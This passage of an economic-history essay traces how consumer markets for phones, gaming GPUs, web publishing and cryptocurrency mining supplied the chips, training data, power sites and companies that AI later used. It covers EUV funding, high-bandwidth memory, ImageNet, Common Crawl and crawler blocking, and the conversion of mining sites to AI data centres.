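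### Who paid for extreme ultraviolet

The industry needed a new way of printing to make still smaller transistors. A lithography machine uses light to project a circuit pattern onto the wafer. The best machines of the 2000s used light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and manufacturers had to print the finest layers in several steps. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so one step can often replace several.

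ASML, a Dutch company, was developing EUV machines but had difficulty producing bright enough light. ASML (2012) reported that in late 2012 its customers had six pre-production machines, which had exposed just over 23,000 wafers in total. That is less than half a month's work for the Arizona site. ASML was also taking over Cymer, which made light sources.

ASML's three largest customers put up money in 2012. Intel hoped to bring forward extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography and the move from 300-millimetre to 450-millimetre wafers by as much as two years (Intel, 2012).

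| Customer | For research, over five years | For ASML shares |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | €829 million | about €2.5 billion (15%) |
| TSMC | €276 million | €838 million (5%) |
| Samsung | about €275 million | €503 million (3%) |
| Total | €1.38 billion | €3.85 billion (23%) |

ASML returned the larger sum, the proceeds of the share sale, to its other shareholders, so the customers' direct contribution to research was €1.38 billion, or about €276 million a year. Part of that went toward the larger wafers, which never reached production. Intel also committed in advance to buying machines. This may have mattered as much as the cash because it reduced the risk that ASML would finish a machine nobody ordered.

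Three companies that earned most of their revenue from PCs, phones and memory had thus helped pay to develop the EUV machines later needed to make AI chips. Researchers had already been developing EUV for decades, so the companies funded only part of the work. The industry expected to begin volume production with EUV in 2014 but, even with this money, did not begin until around 2019. Intel, which had provided 60% of the research money, began after TSMC and Samsung.

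The A100's version of the 7-nanometre process did not use EUV. Nvidia's first data-centre chip made with EUV was the H100, in 2022. It used a process from TSMC's 5-nanometre family, which phone chips had used since 2020, so AI chips again followed phone chips by about two years.

### High-bandwidth memory and a gaming card

A processor that multiplies faster also has to fetch numbers faster. Graphics cards traditionally used GDDR, a type of DRAM that sits in separate chips around the processor and sends data very quickly over relatively few wires. By the mid-2000s, this memory was using a lot of power. Engineers at ATI, which AMD bought in 2006, began work on an alternative in 2006 or 2007, according to *AMD: Work on HBM started in 2006-2007* (De Maesschalck, 2015).

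High-bandwidth memory stacks DRAM chips, connects them through vertical wires in the silicon, and places the stack beside the processor. The short distances allow many more wires, and each can run more slowly. According to KitGuru, a hardware news site, the first version had four memory chips on a base chip and 1,024 data wires, each carrying one billion bits a second. That is 128 gigabytes a second per stack. CDRinfo's *SK Hynix Ramps Production of High Bandwidth Memory* reports that this version used half the power of the GDDR graphics memory of the time.

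AMD needed a memory manufacturer to make the stacks. Smith (2015), in *AMD Dives Deep On High Bandwidth Memory*, recalls that few people noticed when AMD announced a partnership with Hynix, now SK hynix, in 2011. An industry standard followed in October 2013. The first graphics card with the new memory was the Radeon R9 Fury X, which AMD presented at a video-game trade show in June 2015. Its four stacks provided 512 gigabytes a second of bandwidth but only 4 gigabytes of capacity.

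Nvidia adopted high-bandwidth memory for its data-centre chips a year later. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that Nvidia's first cards with this memory reached 732 gigabytes a second, more than twice the bandwidth of the best card in the previous generation, but had half the memory capacity of the largest-capacity older card.

Gamers were the first customers for this stacked memory, but it was expensive, and gaming cards mostly went back to GDDR while data-centre buyers kept paying for the faster memory. PC and phone buyers made a more lasting contribution by buying ordinary DRAM. SK hynix built the first stacks with a 20-nanometre-class DRAM process, a generation of manufacturing that also supplied memory for PCs and phones. Sales of stacked memory had to fund only the stacking and the connection to the processor.

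### How much came from the factories

A new GPU may be faster because the factory made smaller and better transistors, or because the designers used them better. In *The Accelerator Wall*, Fuchs and Wentzlaff tried to separate the two effects. From the data sheets of 1,001 GPUs and 1,612 CPUs, they built a model of how fast a chip should be, given its manufacturing generation, size, clock speed and power. They compared its predictions with results from 24 games. Frame rates rose 13 to 16 times between the 65-nanometre and 16-nanometre generations, but better design accounted for a factor of only 1.0 to 1.6.

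Since these factors multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is to count doublings. A 16-fold gain is four doublings, and a factor of 1.6 is about two-thirds of one, so design contributed less than a fifth of the progress in games. Better manufacturing accounts for only part of the rest, which also includes bigger chips and higher power, and buyers pay extra for both.

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* reached a similar result from data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all the growth in speed on ordinary 32-bit calculations, and smaller transistors make room for more cores. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (2019) instead attributes the growth mainly to higher clock speeds, which depend on both the factory and the designers.

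Nvidia's own figures for AI look completely different. Nvidia's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) divides a thousandfold gain in the speed of running neural networks on one chip, from 2012 to the H100:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Shorter number formats, from 32 bits down to 8 | 16 |
| Instructions that do many operations at once | 12.5 |
| Skipping zeros in the network's weights | 2 |
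| Better manufacturing processes | 2.5 |

Manufacturing accounts for 1.3 of the ten doublings in Nvidia's list, or 13%. Nvidia sells designs, so it has a reason to present the gains this way, and the list probably understates the factories' contribution. Nvidia's 2012 chip had about 7 billion transistors, and the H100 has 80 billion. Without the extra transistors, there would have been little room for the special circuits classified as design in the list. The two results are still compatible, because neural networks could use 8-bit arithmetic and games could not.

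None of these studies shows how much of the gain in speed per dollar came from cheaper transistors. For ordinary arithmetic, Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* found that speed per dollar doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021, or about 32% a year. If transistors became 20% to 30% cheaper each year, as Flamm estimates for the decades of steady progress, a dollar bought 25% to 43% more of them annually. By this rough comparison, cheaper transistors could account for the whole gain in ordinary arithmetic.

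But that pace may not have lasted. 3DTested's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports that Milind Shah of Google found the cost per transistor had stopped falling at the 28-nanometre node, which TSMC brought into mass production around 2012. SemiAnalysis disagrees, saying the cost still fell at 5 and even 3 nanometres, but only for customers who ordered large volumes. If Shah is right, later gains per dollar had to come from design or from faster transistors that used less power.

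Manufacturing therefore probably provided most of the improvement in ordinary arithmetic, including four-fifths or more before 2012, and design probably provided most of the extra gain for AI afterwards. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that speed per dollar in Nvidia's data-centre GPUs grew by 31% a year for 32-bit arithmetic and 41% for 16-bit between 2007 and 2025, though launch prices were missing for about a third of the chips. Nvidia added hardware for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 and special circuits for multiplying matrices in 2017, both with AI customers in mind. Before then, GPUs would have improved almost as quickly even if nobody had been training neural networks.

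## How the consumer web produced training data, and whether it still does

The 1.2 million photographs used to train AlexNet came from the web, where people had posted them for their own reasons. The researchers who collected them got the pictures for free but paid people to check what each one showed. Early language models likewise learned from text that people had written for other readers, and AI researchers paid only to copy, sort and clean it. Website owners accepted the copying as long as it brought them visitors, but many no longer accept it, and AI programs write a growing share of new pages.

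### Why people published so much

Advertising paid for many of these pages. The owner of a recipe site earned a little each time someone saw an ad, so each new page that attracted readers brought in more money. Search engines sent readers to these sites, but they needed copies of the pages to search through. They made the copies with crawlers, programs that download a page and then the pages it links to. According to Cloudflare (2025), a company that handles traffic for millions of websites, owners who relied on ad income allowed search crawlers for decades because the crawlers made their sites easier to find.

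Other people published without pay. They uploaded holiday pictures to show their friends, or asked strangers on a forum how to fix a dishwasher, and the strangers answered because they liked helping or being right. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) cites estimates of more than 3 billion photographs on Flickr and a similar number of video clips on YouTube.

People who shared photographs often added titles and tags so others could find them. Image search relied heavily on these words, because computers were still bad at recognising what was in a picture. Millions of photographs therefore had rough labels, which nobody had written for AI. Nearly all of this happened while neural networks were out of favour.

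### ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who joined Princeton in 2007, thought researchers were paying too much attention to algorithms and too little to data. Her project, ImageNet, took its categories from WordNet, a database that arranges about 80,000 groups of nouns from general to specific. For example, "husky" comes under "working dog", which comes under "dog". The team wanted 500 to 1,000 checked photographs for most of these groups.

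Candidate images were easy to find online. The project's poster, ImageNet (2009), lists Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr as sources. Search engines typically showed no more than a thousand results per query, so the team also searched for synonyms, added broader words ("whippet dog"), and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced over 10,000 candidates per category on average.

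Most of the candidates were wrong. Deng and colleagues put the accuracy of image search at around 10%. Li (2010), in *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, a set of slides, gives a better average of 26% for mammals, ranging from 80% for bottlenose dolphins to 1% for the fanaloka, a small carnivore from Madagascar. Someone had to look at every picture, and Li estimated how long that would take for 40,000 categories:

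40,000 categories × 10,000 pictures × 3 checks ÷ 2 pictures per second = 600 million seconds

That is 19 years without a break, or about 83 years of full-time work. At the $10 an hour Li had considered paying students, it would have cost about $1.7 million. The team also tried having software choose the pictures, but gave that up because a dataset made by machines could only match the best algorithms of the time (Li and Deng, 2017, *Where have we been?*).

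In the summer of 2008 the ImageNet team discovered Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. Amazon had opened it in 2005 after using the same approach to find duplicate pages in its own shop, so the labelling also depended on another industry. Workers read a definition and clicked on the pictures that matched it. According to Li's slides, ImageNet had no pictures in July 2008, 3 million by December and 11 million by April 2010. It eventually reached about 15 million, and Li and Deng count 49,000 workers from 167 countries.

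Because workers made mistakes, several of them judged each picture, and the number of votes depended on the category. When two workers agreed that a picture showed a cat, they were right 97% of the time, but this fell to 83% for a Burmese cat, so the team collected more votes on Burmese cats. The team estimated these odds by first collecting at least ten votes on each picture in a small sample from every category. An independent check of 80 categories found that 99.7% of the pictures were labeled correctly.

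The labelling probably cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The workers went through about 160 million candidate pictures. At three votes per picture and two pictures a second, that would take about 67,000 hours, or $670,000 at $10 an hour. Nobody keeps up that speed for long, which would raise the total, but Mechanical Turk workers also earned much less than $10 an hour, which would lower it. Nvidia had spent roughly a thousand times as much on developing the GeForce 8800's chip. Even so, Li struggled to raise the money, and her applications for federal grants failed.

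ImageNet could hardly have been built ten years earlier, because too few photographs, and too few workers to label them, were online. Once there were enough of both, a small academic team built it in less than three years, with 20 times the categories and 100 times the images of earlier hand-labelled datasets.

### Common Crawl, Wikipedia and Reddit

A language model can learn without paid labels because it is trained to predict the next word, which the text already contains. Researchers still needed enough text, and search companies generally did not share their copies of the web.

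Common Crawl is a small nonprofit that crawls the web and gives away the results. Its archive goes back to 2008 and had grown to more than 9.5 petabytes (9.5 million gigabytes) by early 2024, according to Stefan Baack's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Mozilla Foundation, 2024). Baack writes that the founders wanted everyone to have the kind of data that only companies like Google had, and that AI training was never the main purpose. *Financing Common Crawl* dates the first usable data to 2011, when users had to pay Amazon to transfer it. Amazon now sponsors the storage, according to Common Crawl's website.

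A researcher who used Common Crawl got both the writing and the crawling free. They still had to filter the text, since a raw crawl is full of menus, spam, product lists and duplicate pages.

Wikipedia needed much less cleaning. Volunteers write and correct it, and donors pay for the servers. Its licence lets anyone reuse the text, and the foundation that runs it publishes complete copies for download. Wikipedia is small, though. Google's 2018 language model BERT learned from about 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia and 0.8 billion words from books, and a much larger model would need other sources.

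OpenAI used votes on Reddit to pick good pages for training GPT-2, its 2019 language model, because paying people to read through a crawl would have cost too much. Reddit is a discussion site where users post links and vote them up or down. OpenAI took every outside link with a score of at least three, about 45 million in all. After removing duplicates and Wikipedia pages, it had about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text, which it called WebText. Reddit's users had voted to decide what others on the site would see, and OpenAI used their judgements for free, whereas Li had needed to hire people to judge photographs.

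In 2020, OpenAI used WebText to help clean Common Crawl for GPT-3. It trained a small program to recognize pages that resembled WebText, Wikipedia and books, and kept mostly those pages. Filtering the pages this way and removing near-duplicates cut 45 terabytes of text to about 0.57 terabytes.

OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* attributes about 80% of GPT-3's tokens to Common Crawl. (A token is a word or part of a word, about 0.8 English words on average.) That figure is Common Crawl's share of the text OpenAI collected. Only 60% of the training examples came from Common Crawl, because OpenAI used the better sources more often. It trained GPT-3 on Wikipedia more than three times over, but on less than half of the filtered crawl. OpenMined also reports that more than 60% of the language models published between 2019 and 2023 relied on Common Crawl.

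### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data*, a study by Epoch AI, estimated how much public text people have written and when AI developers would use it up. The calculation starts with the size of Google's index, which others had estimated by searching for common words and comparing the number of results with how often those words normally occur. The study put the index at about 250 billion pages, though anything from 100 billion to 1,200 billion was plausible. In Common Crawl, an average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

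250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The study's own median is 510 trillion, because it used a range of values for each quantity instead of one. Its other estimates, in trillions of tokens, are as follows:

| Source | Median | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Web pages that search engines index | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web, including pages search engines cannot reach | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |
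| Images, converted to tokens | 300 | not given |
| Video, converted to tokens | 1,350 | not given |

Villalobos and colleagues calculated the figure for the whole web separately. They used reports from large platforms to estimate that people uploaded 180 to 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. They then scaled that amount by the number of internet users in each year and added up the yearly totals.

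Much of the text is too poor to be useful. Based on filtering experiments, the study assumes that developers can use 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without making the model much worse. But a model can learn from the same text several times, with less benefit from each pass, and the study treats this as equivalent to having up to five times as much text. Keeping a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens and getting three times the value from them gives the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens, which is the study's estimate of the effective stock.

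The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would grow 30-fold, to 300 trillion, in just under four years. The study's median date for using up the stock is 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032.

The web grows far more slowly. Villalobos and colleagues estimated its growth at 0% to 10% a year, because the number of internet users was rising by only 2% to 4% and posts per user seemed roughly constant on platforms such as Twitter. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) puts web data growth at 3% a year, while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes an already acute shortage of data for languages other than English, good code, mathematics and medicine.

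Developers have not run out of text overall. In 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, some of them written by earlier AI models. That total equals about an eighth of the effective stock and is slightly ahead of the study's trend.

Researchers have also found ways to train models on less data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* looked for the best model that could be trained with scarce data and unlimited computing power. Its best recipe combined larger models, stronger measures against memorising, and averaging over several models, and it needed about a fifth as much data as the standard approach. If that held at full scale, it would delay running out of data by about two years, because demand grows fivefold in that time. But the experiment used only 200 million tokens, a fifty-thousandth of a large training set in 2024.

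### Sites that turn crawlers away

AI companies use crawlers to copy web pages, as search engines do, but may send the sites no readers in return, because a chatbot can answer users' questions itself. Site owners can object in robots.txt, a public file listing the pages they don't want crawled. The file works only if the crawler's operator chooses to obey it, because it doesn't block access.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined the sites behind C4, a widely used selection from Common Crawl, and other large text collections. In less than a year, site owners had used robots.txt to put about 5% of the tokens off limits. Terms of service restricted nearly 45%. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a stronger system, dates the change in robots.txt to the year from April 2023 and puts the share at more than a quarter for the best-maintained sites. It also notes that robots.txt and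 terms of service often contradicted each other.

More recent studies count sites instead of tokens, so they don't directly extend that trend. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) examined the million most popular websites in August and September 2025. Of these, 10.6% disallowed OpenAI's training crawler and 9.1% disallowed Anthropic's, compared with 4.0% for Google's search crawler. A year later, 17% of sites using Cloudflare blocked AI training and under 1% blocked search, according to Rijo's *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (2026).

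News sites object the most to AI crawlers. About three-quarters of the publishers in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) had blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point. At the time of the study, the blocking rate was a little under 60% for the 500 largest news sites and less than 10% for leading retailers. Retailers want chatbots to know their products, but newspapers need people to read the articles themselves. *Is Misinformation More Open* (2025) found that reputable news sites keep adding AI crawlers to their block lists and misinformation sites mostly do not, so a crawler that obeys the lists gets a worse selection of news.

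Some site owners now block AI crawlers instead of just asking them to stay away. *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026) reports that Reuters and Time block all AI crawlers except those they have approved. Cloudflare announced in *Your site, your rules* (2026) that from 15 September 2026 it would block training crawlers by default on new customers' pages that carry ads. Ads once gave owners a reason to let crawlers in, but Cloudflare now treats them as a sign that the owner wants human visitors.

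Google, Apple and Microsoft each use one crawler for both search and AI training, so a site owner who blocks it disappears from that company's search results. In September Cloudflare added a setting that lets these crawlers in for search and asks the three companies, through robots.txt, not to train on what they collect. The setting also blocks crawlers that only gather training data, such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. Rijo points out that the owner still has to trust the three search companies to respect the request, and Microsoft does not plan to support it until early 2027.

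Other operators may not deserve trust either. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) cites research by Kim and colleagues showing that crawlers obey strict rules less often than lenient ones.

All this slows the growth of the stock of web data more than it shrinks it, since a site that closes to crawlers today cannot recall copies made earlier. *How Do Data Owners Say No* (2025) examined an image dataset drawn from Common Crawl, which obeys robots.txt files. Among the dataset's sources, it found about 353,000 instances of these files that mention Common Crawl's crawler, probably because the owners objected after the crawler had visited.

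The loss also looks small beside the growth in demand. If the 17% of sites that refuse training had an average amount of text, losing them all would make the stock run out only two or three months sooner. But these sites probably have better text than average, and more of it is recent. Longpre and colleagues expected restrictions to push training data towards older material and away from news and forums.

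### Paying for permission

Some website owners now sell data they used to give away. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* notes that certain news sites refuse every major AI crawler except one, whose operator has a licence. In early 2024, shortly before going public, Reddit disclosed data-licensing contracts worth $203 million over two to three years. OpenAI had used the site's votes for free five years earlier.

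In June 2025 a federal judge in California held that Anthropic could legally train on books it had bought, but not keep a permanent library of pirated ones. That September the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The settlement covered past copying and gave no licence for future copying.

At $3,000 for a book of 100,000 words, a token costs about 2.4 cents. Ten trillion tokens, a large training set in 2024, would cost $240 billion at that price. The price is based on piracy damages, which are far higher than an ordinary licence fee, and few web pages are worth as much as a book. But most of the groups that built early language models could not have afforded such a training set even at a hundredth of that price, and they could work at that scale because the text was free.

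### Pages written by AI

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They ran two AI-text detectors and corrected the results for the detectors' errors. Pages from before 2022, when there was almost no AI text, helped them estimate how often the detectors raise false alarms. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the previous two years.

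Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) gives a much lower figure. It used one of the same detectors on 490,000 English-language pages, without correcting for errors, and found strong signs of AI authorship on around 10% of those sampled in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026). Some of the gap probably comes from how the studies treated edited text and pages that the detector missed. Pew's restriction to English cannot explain it, since Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages.

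The share is higher among new pages. Pew Research Center found signs of AI in more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Pew warns that these pages are not a random sample of the web, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, but it cites a study of newly archived websites that found a similar share, 35%. Visokay and colleagues also cite work by the company Graphite, which found that the AI share of new English-language articles stopped rising between early 2025 and early 2026. The overall share can still rise as new pages replace older ones.

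These figures suggest that the live web may no longer be gaining pages written entirely by people, which would complicate estimates of the stock. If AI text was on 24% of pages in August 2026, up 8.1 points in a year, the share without it fell from about 84% to 76%. The web would have had to grow by about 11% that year to keep the number of pages without AI text constant, but Epoch AI's range for its growth goes up to only 10%. This comparison is rough because it counts pages, not words, and counts a page with one edited paragraph as AI text.

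AI text is more common on less prominent sites. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many well-linked sites link to them. They found AI text on 11.6% of pages in the top group, which includes the Internet Archive and Harvard, and on 27.5% in the lowest, which includes a Swedish rabbit breeder and a French roofing contractor. The two lowest groups accounted for about four-fifths of the increase in AI text since 2021. Pew found AI text on about 1% of pages from American universities and government bodies. A developer who wants human writing can favour such sites, or use crawls from before 2022.

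When developers deliberately train on AI text, as Alibaba did, they choose the subject and check the results. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall* (2025) lists problems with relying on such text: nobody can verify its quality on open-ended subjects, and it lacks the variety of human language.

### What would accumulate during a stall

If AI research stalled for five years while the web's text kept growing by 3% a year, there would be 16% more text at the end. At 10% a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, there would be 61% more. Cheaper chips, at the 30% yearly gain assumed earlier, would give a lab 3.7 times as much compute for the same budget. To use all of it while increasing its network and its text by the same factor, the lab would need 1.9 times as much text (the square root of 3.7), so the web's growth alone would not be enough.

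Whether the web still produces useful new text might not matter, because the unused stock is much bigger. If the effective stock is about 300 trillion tokens and large training sets use a few tens of trillions, a lab could double its text without any new writing. The overhang in text therefore consists mostly of what people have already published, and a stall in research would add little to it. A stall could even make new text less useful, since people could keep using finished models to write web pages.

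Video would probably accumulate faster than text. People film on their phones to share with friends, and advertisers pay the platforms that host the videos. Epoch AI's estimate for video, converted into tokens, is already more than twice its estimate for text on the indexed web. But the conversion is only a rough measure of size, and it is uncertain how much training on more video improves a model's writing or reasoning. Much of the video is also on YouTube, which belongs to Google, so other labs could not simply download it after a stall.

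Phones also hold private messages, photographs and records of where their owners have been. People would produce these even without AI, but privacy law and the owners' wishes keep most of them out of training sets. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall* proposes using phones and other personal devices for training, partly because public text is running short. That would require the owners' consent and new ways of training across millions of slow connections, so this data is closer to a mining ASIC than to a gaming card in how hard it is to convert to AI use.

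Cars can record data without anyone keeping it. Buyers pay for cameras and radar that help with parking and braking, so the number of these sensors would keep growing even if AI stalled. But sending and storing all the footage is expensive, and carmakers that save clips often do so to train driving software. If they lost interest in AI, cars would still film the road, but most of the footage would be lost.

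Data that someone keeps for another purpose is more dependable. Weather services store decades of measurements to study and forecast the weather, and AI forecasting models have already learned from those archives. Hospitals keep scans to care for patients, and manufacturers log the state of their machines so they can repair them in time. These records would all grow during a stall, though each kind would mainly help AI within its own field.

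Other data exists only because AI companies order it. Firms such as Mercor hire doctors, lawyers and programmers to write difficult tasks and grade the answers. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies* attributes the firm's growth to a few large customers, so it would have little work if they stopped buying. Training environments also depend on demand from AI companies, because nobody else needs these imitation websites, offices or software projects, where a model practises a task and a program scores the result.

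Whether AI companies would keep ordering such data depends on the cause of the stall. If they stopped, the tasks they already owned would lose value as the software those tasks imitate changed and as they became too easy for better models. The experts would return to other work, so a lab that resumed after five years would have to hire doctors and other experts again, though it would still have plenty of old web pages.

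## How cryptocurrency miners became suppliers of computing for AI

Cryptocurrency miners, like gamers and people posting on the web, built up inputs that AI companies later wanted. They bought graphics cards by the tens of thousands and connected industrial sites to the electricity grid. The cards were of little use for training large models, but AI companies now pay billions of dollars for the sites and their power.

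### What miners do, and why they used two kinds of chip

A cryptocurrency is digital money without a central bank. Many computers keep copies of its payment record, and bitcoin miners compete to add the next batch of payments, called a block. A miner's machine combines the block with an arbitrary number and puts the result through a fixed formula whose output nobody can predict without running it. If the output falls below a target, the miner wins newly created coins; otherwise, the machine tries another number. The bitcoin software adjusts the target so that somebody wins about every ten minutes, however many machines take part. A miner's income therefore depends on its share of all guesses worldwide, and its main running cost is electricity.

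Bitcoin mining requires a great deal of simple arithmetic and almost no memory. A chip made up only of circuits for that arithmetic easily outperforms a general-purpose processor, so miners, who had moved from CPUs to GPUs around 2010, began switching to these single-purpose chips, called ASICs, in 2013.

Ethereum, a rival currency launched in 2015, used a formula that its designers had chosen to make such chips less worthwhile. Each guess required 64 reads of 128 bytes from unpredictable places in a large table, or 8,192 bytes in all. The speed of a card's memory therefore limited how fast it could guess. For Nvidia's RTX 3070, a gaming card from 2020, the limit was:

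448 billion bytes per second ÷ 8,192 bytes per guess ≈ 55 million guesses per second

Games had already created a market for graphics cards with fast memory. Makers of Ethereum ASICs had to buy much the same memory, so their chips had a far smaller advantage over GPUs than bitcoin ASICs did. Some companies sold Ethereum ASICs from 2018, but GPUs remained competitive until Ethereum mining ended.

### CoreWeave before the end of Ethereum mining

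CoreWeave, now one of the largest companies renting out GPUs for AI, began as a hobby of natural-gas traders. According to a 2021 company history, they set up a single GPU on a pool table in a Manhattan office in 2016 to mine Ethereum. The operation moved to a garage in New Jersey. When cryptocurrency prices collapsed in 2018 and 2019, CoreWeave bought equipment from struggling miners and ended up with tens of thousands of GPUs and seven sites. At one point it was the largest Ethereum miner in the United States, according to The Stack's *How CoreWeave went all-in on Nvidia to take on Big Cloud*, based on a 2023 interview with co-founder Brian Venturo.

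According to the company history, CoreWeave chose hardware that could earn money immediately and later do other demanding work, which Bitcoin ASICs could not do. In 2019 it bought an image-rendering service. Then an acquaintance asked whether CoreWeave could run the AI model behind a text adventure game, and Venturo realised that small companies had trouble renting large numbers of GPUs. Michael Intrator, the chief executive, told Fortune (2024) that the founders still had no idea how big AI would become.

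CoreWeave moved into AI training by working with EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, according to Best of AI's summary of a TechCrunch article. In February 2022, seven months before Ethereum mining ended, EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B, a language model with 20 billion parameters. It had trained the model on 96 Nvidia A100 data-centre GPUs that CoreWeave supplied. CoreWeave was already using different hardware for AI than for mining.

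### What carried over in September 2022

On 15 September 2022 Ethereum stopped using miners and switched to proof of stake, in which people who deposit some of the currency take turns adding blocks, and lose part of their deposit if they cheat. The other currencies that GPUs could mine were much too small to occupy all the cards. CoreWeave was already renting out chips for AI, and it concentrated on that once it could no longer mine Ethereum, according to The Block, a cryptocurrency news site.

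Gaming cards were badly suited to training a model like EleutherAI's. The RTX 3070 has 8 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per parameter, the model's 20 billion parameters take up 40 gigabytes, so holding the finished model alone would take five cards. Training typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer also stores the current adjustment to each parameter and running averages of earlier adjustments. That comes to 320 gigabytes, which would completely fill 40 cards.

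The connections between the cards were an even bigger problem. Mining requires sending very little data to each card, so miners often attached each one through a single data lane that carried about 1 gigabyte a second at best. Cards that train a model together have to exchange their adjustments to the model at every step. Sending 40 gigabytes takes 40 seconds through one such lane and less than a tenth of a second through the A100's direct links. EleutherAI's model took 150,000 steps, so sending that much at each step through the slow lanes would have added more than two months. Engineers can reduce this traffic, and a gaming card on its own can still render images or run a small model. But new software alone could not turn a warehouse of mining cards into a competitive machine for training large models.

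CoreWeave's later growth owed little to its mining sites either. CoreWeave's *Prospectus* of March 2025, which it published before selling shares to the public, gives these figures:

| End of year | Data centres | GPUs | Active power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3 | over 17,000 | about 10 megawatts |
| 2023 | 10 | over 53,000 | over 70 megawatts |
| 2024 | 32 | over 250,000 | over 360 megawatts |

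The company had mentioned seven facilities in 2021, so it had probably closed some by the end of 2022, unless it was counting differently. Even if everything running at the end of 2022 dated from the mining years and was still in use two years later, it would have supplied less than 3% of the power at that point.

The people and their contacts mattered more. Albergotti (2025) reports in *Despite CoreWeave's relentless pursuit of compute, questions remain about AI* that CoreWeave had about 50 employees in late 2022. Venturo told him that running GPUs in dusty mining sheds, one of them like a chicken coop, had taught the staff to deal with failures at scale. A single failure can interrupt thousands of GPUs working on one model, so CoreWeave developed a system to find and remove weak ones early. Venturo has an interest in presenting the mining years as good preparation, but large customers kept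 signing contracts.

According to The Stack, CoreWeave's partnership with Nvidia also helped it get GPUs just as Ethereum mining was ending. In late 2022 Nvidia's chief executive questioned the founders for an hour and a half, then decided to invest. ChatGPT came out at about the same time, and GPUs became very hard to get.

Mining profits could not have paid for CoreWeave's later expansion. The company's total revenue in 2022 was $15.8 million, enough to buy about 530 H100s at roughly $30,000 each. By the end of 2024 it had raised $12.9 billion in debt commitments, much of it secured on the GPUs and on customers' promises to pay. Unlike gamers, who had helped to create a chip that AI could use, Ethereum miners mainly contributed a small company that knew how to run many GPUs and where to buy more.

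### Converting a bitcoin site

Bitcoin miners had no useful chips to offer AI companies, but they had much more electricity. A miner looks for cheap power in bulk and can put up with a remote site. After China banned mining in 2021, many operators moved to the United States, and Texas became a favourite location. Turning one of their sites into an AI data centre means replacing most of what stands on it:

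| Part of the site | At a typical bitcoin mine | For AI |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Often remote | Kept |
| Grid connection and substation | Supplies the whole site | Kept, sometimes enlarged |
| Power contract | Cheap, often with agreed interruptions | Kept or renegotiated |
| Machines | ASICs | GPUs |
| Building | Simple shed or containers | Usually a new hall |
| Cooling | Fans and outside air | Liquid piped to the chips |
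| Backup power | Usually none | Batteries and generators |
| Data links | Ordinary internet connection | Several fibre routes |

The owner first has to check what the power contract allows. A bitcoin miner loses only an hour's income by switching off for an hour, and some miners are paid to do it. In August 2023 the Texas miner Riot earned $31.7 million in electricity credits, more than the bitcoin it produced that month was worth. A company serving chatbot users can't simply turn off its machines on a hot afternoon, so it may need an uninterrupted supply, or backup generators and batteries.

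The owner can keep the substation, which lowers the voltage of the incoming power, but sells the ASICs or moves them to another mine, and usually puts up a new building. Nvidia's GB300 system packs 72 GPUs into one cabinet that draws over 120 kilowatts, about as much as 35 mining machines. Fans blowing outside air through a shed cannot cool such a cabinet, so the new building needs pumps and pipes that carry liquid to the chips.

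Cabling is another large job. A cluster of 32,000 GPUs may need about 600 miles of fibre and 80,000 connections, according to CoreWeave's prospectus. Bitcoin machines hardly need to communicate with one another, since each can make its guesses alone.

### Costs and time per megawatt

Hut 8, a bitcoin miner, is building a data centre called River Bend in Louisiana. Its first phase has 245 megawatts of IT capacity, meaning power for the computers themselves. According to the law firm King & Spalding, $3.25 billion of notes were issued for the project, or about $13 million of debt per megawatt. Hut 8 planned to borrow up to 85% of the cost, according to The Energy Mag's *Hut 8 Shares Jump 20% After $7B Fluidstack AI Data Center Lease* (2025). If the notes cover 85%, the full cost is about $16 million per megawatt.

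The chips cost even more. IREN, another bitcoin miner, agreed to pay Dell $5.8 billion for GPUs and related equipment to fill 200 megawatts of capacity, or $29 million per megawatt. Based on these two sets of figures, a megawatt of working AI capacity costs around $45 million, nearly all of it for things a bitcoin mine does not have.

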